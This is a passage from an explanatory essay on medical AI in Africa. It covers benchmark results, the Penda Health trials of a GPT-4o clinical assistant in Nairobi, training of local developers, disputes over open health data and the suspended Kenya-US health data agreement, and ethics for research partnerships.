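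That gap doesn't prove that the models lacked African data, since the African questions may have been harder. Unexpectedly, the models did better on questions that mentioned African places than on those that did not. General progress also raised scores. GPT-3.5 scored 56% and its successor GPT-4 scored 76%, although neither had trained on these questions. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) lists a score of 85.7%. Google has since used AfriMed-QA to both train and test its medical model MedGemma. The benchmark is strong evidence that local test questions are needed, but weaker evidence that local training data is.

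The most direct evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda built AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Penda adapted the model to its clinics by adding summaries of clinical guidelines, details of its setting and examples of each signal to the instructions sent with each query, rather than by retraining it on Penda's records. Early versions showed red too often for gaps in a patient's history, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept red for missing vital signs.

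*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI staff, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

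In a randomised trial that followed, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in failures, although the raw count was slightly higher with the tool. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, said that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

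The tool did improve the records. A panel of Kenyan family physicians more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when clinicians had used it. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 4.2% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

Penda's results are evidence that a model can be useful without training on local data. They don't show whether such training would improve it, because neither study included a locally trained model for comparison. GPT-4o also received local knowledge without being trained on it, through written guidelines and staff who adjusted the alerts. Written instructions can't make up for an unfamiliar scanner as easily, so the finding may not extend to imaging. Testing whether the tool worked also required Kenyan patient records in both studies.

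### Using a model that works unequally

Gichoya does not expect any dataset or correction to make a model perform equally for everyone. "The search for a perfect model is not practical," she told Brown, and she recommends thorough testing, human oversight and corrective measures instead. She does not require equal performance before using a model, and was willing to deploy the HIV prevention model that helped men but not women while investigating the difference. She also warns that alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, can be as dangerous as bias in the algorithm.

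## Sharing African health data and training African researchers

Testing a model in Nairobi requires Kenyan records and people in Kenya who can judge the results. Gichoya worked to meet both needs long before she studied bias in AI, as a developer and trainer for OpenMRS, an open-source medical record project she joined as a student.

### Lessons from record systems

Mathur, Purkayastha and Gichoya (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Global Health*, drew lessons for AI from OpenMRS and from DHIS2, a health information system that began in South Africa in response to the inequalities of apartheid. Both projects made future users co-designers, and OpenMRS spread to 42 countries and DHIS2 to 67. But OpenMRS needed about 24 months on average to train a developer, and by then better-paying employers were often recruiting the same person.

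People often justify medical AI in Africa as a substitute for missing experts. Mathur and colleagues argue that this reasoning suits countries with shrinking workforces, while Africa's is growing and could fill the gaps itself. But a larger workforce doesn't produce radiologists unless someone pays for their training and their posts, and a patient with a stroke can't wait for either. They are more convincing on the narrower point that a tool working alone, outside the staff's routine, may improve diagnosis for a while but does little to build the clinic's own skills.

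Cost is another obstacle. One American hospital system would have had to spend nearly $220,000 to validate and install a single kidney disease tool. Some companies let hospitals use an algorithm in exchange for labelled data, but in poorer countries the specialist hospitals that could make such a deal are in large cities, far from many patients.

The paper also gives an example of why old records need local interpretation. When HIV drugs were scarce, programmes gave them only to the sickest patients, those whose count of certain white blood cells had fallen below 200. As funding grew, the threshold rose to 350. The shortage seldom appears in the records, so a model trained on the earlier records could learn to start treatment late.

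Gichoya emphasizes people more than software in her account of this period. In *Building an open medical records system for the developing world*, an interview with Opensource.com, she describes installing OpenMRS at a clinic in Kibera, a Nairobi slum, with Peter, a hospital helper who had no computing skills. Teaching him took longer than she had planned, and she was sometimes tempted to do the work herself. The installation became her longest-running one, and Peter went on to study computer science and open a computer school in his village. This is a single case, and she says that not all such efforts turn out so well.

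She also explains how OpenMRS chose its licence, which lets anyone sell add-on modules but requires developers to share their work on the platform itself. Local companies can therefore earn money while the core stays open. But *Write code, save lives* (Sims, Gichoya and colleagues, 2019) found that the economic opportunities openness creates can make it harder to sustain the community. Gichoya couldn't find developers for a radiology system for poorer countries. She and some colleagues started a new community, LibreHealth, partly to move development to the places that use the software.

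### How hive learning works

At the time of her 2022 talk, Gichoya was a data scholar for DS-I Africa, a post attached to the biomedical imaging and international research arms of the US National Institutes of Health. The programme's four funding calls had drawn 110 applications representing 28 countries.

Her proposal for hive learning builds on "village mentoring", a practice of MIT Critical Data, a research network founded by the physician Leo Celi. In *Village mentoring and hive learning*, Cosgriff, Charpignon and colleagues (2021) contrast this practice with the usual laboratory, where a senior scientist heads a hierarchy and trainees specialise narrowly in the hope of winning their own grants. In village mentoring, a person may teach on one project and learn on the next. For example, a lung specialist explains types of mechanical ventilation to programmers, and a statistician runs a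 session on causal methods. The network also maintains MIMIC, an open database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, with shared code for analysing it.

Gichoya is one of the paper's seven authors and answers several questions in it under her own name. She puts trust first, and says that having existing members introduce newcomers shortens the time people need to start working together. Academic credit is harder to share, because careers depend on being the first or last author of a paper. She suggests dividing a project into parts that yield several papers. She also warns that programming can intimidate doctors, and advises teams to agree on what each member will contribute, such as finding data or supervising students.

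For DS-I Africa, she proposed adding teachers and local community members to the clinicians, data scientists and students. The hive should leave behind a support network that helps students persevere as the field changes.

One of her slides describes the kind of problem such a team could take on. Researchers in Namibia wanted to know whether a particular HIV drug was causing anaemia, but the pharmacy, clinic and laboratory databases shared no patient number, so they matched records by probability. They linked 76% of the 12,358 pharmacy records to clinic records and 58% to laboratory records. A programmer can do the matching, but someone who knows the clinics is better placed to say which patients are missing from the linked data.

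A datathon applies the method in a few days, with mixed teams analysing shared data. Celi has organised more than 50, according to Brown University's *'Datathon' convenes high schoolers, scientists, clinicians to solve health care challenges* (2024). *Innovating Challenges and Experiences in Emory Health AI Bias Datathon* (Paddo, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2025), on which Gichoya is the last of five authors, describes one held in Atlanta in August 2023. The organisers registered 112 participants and 17 mentors and formed 13 groups. The groups spent about a day and a half using Emory's records and scans, including EMBED, to work on problems such as detecting bias in imaging models and testing ChatGPT on health questions.

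Thirty-five participants answered a survey afterwards. Of these, 97% said they were very likely to recommend the event, 80% strongly agreed that their team had exchanged expertise, and 69% felt more confident about working across disciplines. The respondents were fewer than a third of those who registered, and they may have been the most enthusiastic. The organisers didn't test participants' knowledge before and after the event. Most participants were computer or data scientists, so the groups were probably less mixed than the method requires. Paddo and colleagues cite a larger survey of datathons in Sydney, Singapore and Beijing, which had 301 replies from 467 people and also found positive experiences. Neither survey measured whether participants were doing better research a year later.

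The organisers concluded that some newcomers needed teaching first, and Emory University advertised a four-day summer school before the 2024 datathon. The school was also in Atlanta, which limits how useful it is to students in Africa. One participant in 2023 had been unable to get a US visa for postgraduate study and had gone to Australia instead. Students anywhere can learn the method on American records, but they need African data to study African patients.

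### The dispute over open data

Open data would let researchers without a large hospital's records build and test models. In *Call to action for global and national actors for open health data*, Alberto, Alberto and Marcelo (2023) argue from the Philippines for free and unrestricted access. Cosgriff and colleagues list closed data among the faults of a research system that "preserves existing power structures". Closed data can also exclude people working locally. According to *Putting health facilities on the map* (2025), governments in sub-Saharan Africa hardly share even basic data about health facilities with local partners such as charities.

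Scientists who promise to share their data often don't. Watson, Gallifant and colleagues (2023), with Gichoya as seventh of nine authors, call this "Open Data in Appearance Only" in *Delivering on NIH data sharing requirements*. They cite a study in which 80% of the scientists asked for their data never replied, and only half of those who replied sent any. They put the total failure rate at 93%, although these figures imply 90%. Their main concern is that nobody can check the results, so patients whose treatment depends on those results bear the risk of an error. They don't discuss poorer countries, but a researcher in Kampala with no connections is probably less likely to get a reply than a colleague of the person who holds the data.

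Hospitals often refuse to share data on privacy grounds, but Watson and colleagues argue that hospitals tend to overestimate the risk. In one study, researchers used newspaper stories to match 28% of names in Maine and 34% in Vermont to individual hospital stays. After stricter removal of identifying details, the figures fell to 3.2% and 10.6%. The Vermont figure is still high, and the study used American rather than African records.

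Critics of open release also ask who benefits from it. In *Research ethics and artificial intelligence for global health*, Shaw, Ali and colleagues (2024) report early evidence of one form of data colonialism, in which developers from rich countries acquire health data in poorer countries to avoid stricter rules. Gichoya is the sixth of the paper's eleven authors.

Watson and colleagues unintentionally strengthen this objection. They reassure reluctant data owners that they lose little by publishing, because anyone hoping to profit from the data still needs specialists, lawyers and computing power, all of which a hospital in western Kenya may lack.

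The objection applies to opening African records. When an American hospital opens its own records, African researchers can learn from them without African patients giving anything up. Keeping African records closed doesn't benefit the patients either, and this is the best reply to people who oppose exporting any African data.

Controlled access lies between the two positions. Users of MIMIC must complete training and sign an agreement before downloading the latest version. *The Malaria Vaccine Implementation Programme reduced clinical malaria in Kenya* (2026) makes its clinic data available only with the Kenyan health ministry's approval. This keeps the decision in Kenya, but a researcher's access depends on how quickly and fairly the ministry answers.

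### Kenya's agreement with the United States

On 4 December 2025, Kenya and the United States signed a health agreement that JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026) values at $2.5 billion. Under it, Kenya would transfer extensive health and epidemiological data to American institutions. The Consumers Federation of Kenya (COFEK) and others challenged the agreement, and within a week Kenya's High Court had suspended the transfer of medical data.

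JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* (2025) reports that the petitioners relied on the constitutional right to privacy and three Kenyan statutes, and complained that the public and parliament had been given too little say. The government had not yet published the agreement. Mwakilishi's *Court Suspends Kenya–US Health Agreement over Data Privacy Concerns* (2025) adds COFEK's argument that once the data leave, Kenya can no longer decide how others use them. Nation reported that the petitioners told the court the harm would be irreversible and could include stigma. *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (2025), an article on the human rights questions, also raises issues of consent and accountability.

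The health minister, Aden Duale, denied that the agreement would expose personal medical information to foreigners. He said it complied with Kenya's data protection law and promised to produce the full documents in court, according to allAfrica's *MOH Vows Full Disclosure in Court to Defend Suspended Health Data Deal* (2025). The suspension was still in force in late January 2026, and the court was due to return to the case on 12 February. The outcome matters beyond Kenya because the United States was pursuing similar agreements with other African states, according to LEX Africa's *High Court Temporarily Restrains Implementation of Kenya–US Health Framework* (2026).

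This was a transfer between governments rather than a public release of a dataset. Publishing the agreement and debating it in parliament would address the complaint about secrecy, but Kenya still couldn't recall a copy that had already left the country. That problem is even greater with open release. Duale's assurance that the agreement is lawful doesn't resolve it either, because the worry is about what happens if someone later breaks the terms.

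### Rules for research partnerships

Shaw and colleagues report on a bioethics forum in Cape Town in November 2022, with 87 participants from 31 countries. The participants first asked whether a problem needs AI. They thought AI suited a Zambian project that used the shape of patients' ears to link them to their records. They had doubts about an Indian hospital's system for improving handwashing, which led people to game the algorithm.

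The paper lists nine recommendations, although its abstract mentions eight. Among other things, it recommends that researchers involve communities early, that partners agree in advance how to share knowledge and financial gains, and that ethics committees assess an AI system's likely effects, consulting AI specialists when needed. According to the paper, however, committees may lack the power to enforce fair partnerships, so much depends on funders and national law.

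Kenya has such a law. According to Shaw and colleagues, its Data Protection Act requires any internationally funded project to have a local principal investigator, the scientist in charge, who is accountable for how the team shares and uses data. This gives Kenyan authorities someone local to question. But if the foreign partner holds the money, the servers and the code, the Kenyan scientist may have to answer for decisions made abroad. The rule therefore works best where local researchers have enough technical training to challenge their partners.

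*Principles and implementation strategies for equitable and representative academic partnerships* (Campbell, Bear Don't Walk and colleagues, 2025) sets out five principles from a 2023 workshop: ethical collaboration, research done with communities, engagement with everyone who has a stake, projects that can last, and fair representation in producing knowledge. Only 24 people attended, largely from American universities, so the principles draw on a narrower group than their subject calls for.

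Gichoya, the fourth of eight authors, presented the case on representation with Andrew Kanter. Scientists in sub-Saharan Africa were the first to sequence the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and other countries responded with travel bans that hurt the region's economies. Gichoya and Kanter conclude that those who contribute knowledge and data must benefit from it. They also predict that people will be less willing to share in the next pandemic, which is a practical reason to treat contributors fairly.

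A case from the Dominican Republic shows how a partnership can fail on a smaller scale. A clinic's senior nurse used a digital tool to record home visits. The tool worked well, but the software cost too much to keep, and the staff had trouble getting their own data out of it.

### When a check for bias requires recording tribe

Gakii Masunga presented to the forum a project to record sensitive identities such as tribe, clan or religion in South Africa, Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda and the United States. The team wanted the dataset to include enough people from each group. Some members might want to be counted, while others might refuse, especially where past oppression has left little trust in international organisations.

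Letting each patient decide respects the refusals but can distort the results. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, 800 from a majority and 200 from a minority, and a model finds 720 of the majority's cases, or 90%. Half of the minority patients let the team record their group, and the model finds 90 of those 100 cases. The other half, who live further away and have poorer scans, refuse, and the model finds only 60 of their 100. The true detection rate for the minority is 75%. In the data, however, those who refused look the same as the majority, so the team calculates

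$$S_{\text{minority}} = \frac{90}{100} = 90\%, \qquad S_{\text{others}} = \frac{720 + 60}{900} \approx 87\%$$

The model appears to serve the minority slightly better than everyone else, when it actually misses a quarter of their cases.

A team could reduce the risk to patients by recording the label only in a small test set, keeping that set in the country and publishing only the detection rates. It would still have to persuade enough people to take part, so the forum's advice to start working with communities early matters here. Even if every participant consents, a study reporting that a disease is common in one tribe may stigmatize members who refused to take part. Shaw and colleagues cite work suggesting that current rules may prevent ethics committees from considering such harm to groups.

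The law may prohibit this check. Shaw and colleagues state that it is illegal in South Africa and Rwanda to collect information such as race and tribal identity. That is doubtful for South Africa, where the census asks people for their population group. South Africa was also one of the countries in Masunga's project. The claim is more plausible for Rwanda, which removed ethnicity from identity cards after the 1994 genocide, but that change alone doesn't ban researchers from collecting it. Where a ban exists, researchers could compare districts or languages instead, but these may combine several groups or reveal the identity the law is meant to protect.

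### Local control in Rwanda

Rwanda chose early on to keep the software and data of its OpenMRS system under local control. Campbell and colleagues describe how a one-year course trained 34 developers between 2008 and 2011. The health ministry hired many of them and installed the system in more than 350 facilities, with help from foreign partners. Rwanda has since maintained and upgraded it with less outside money than other East African countries received. OpenMRS had lost developers to other employers in its early years. Rwanda did better, probably because the ministry offered the developers jobs.

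In a 2018 survey of 90 users at 54 facilities, most had a good opinion of the system, but 18% said it was available only about half the time and another 7% said almost never or never. If staff don't later enter the visits that took place during outages, a model trained on the records would learn least about patients at the clinics with the worst connections.
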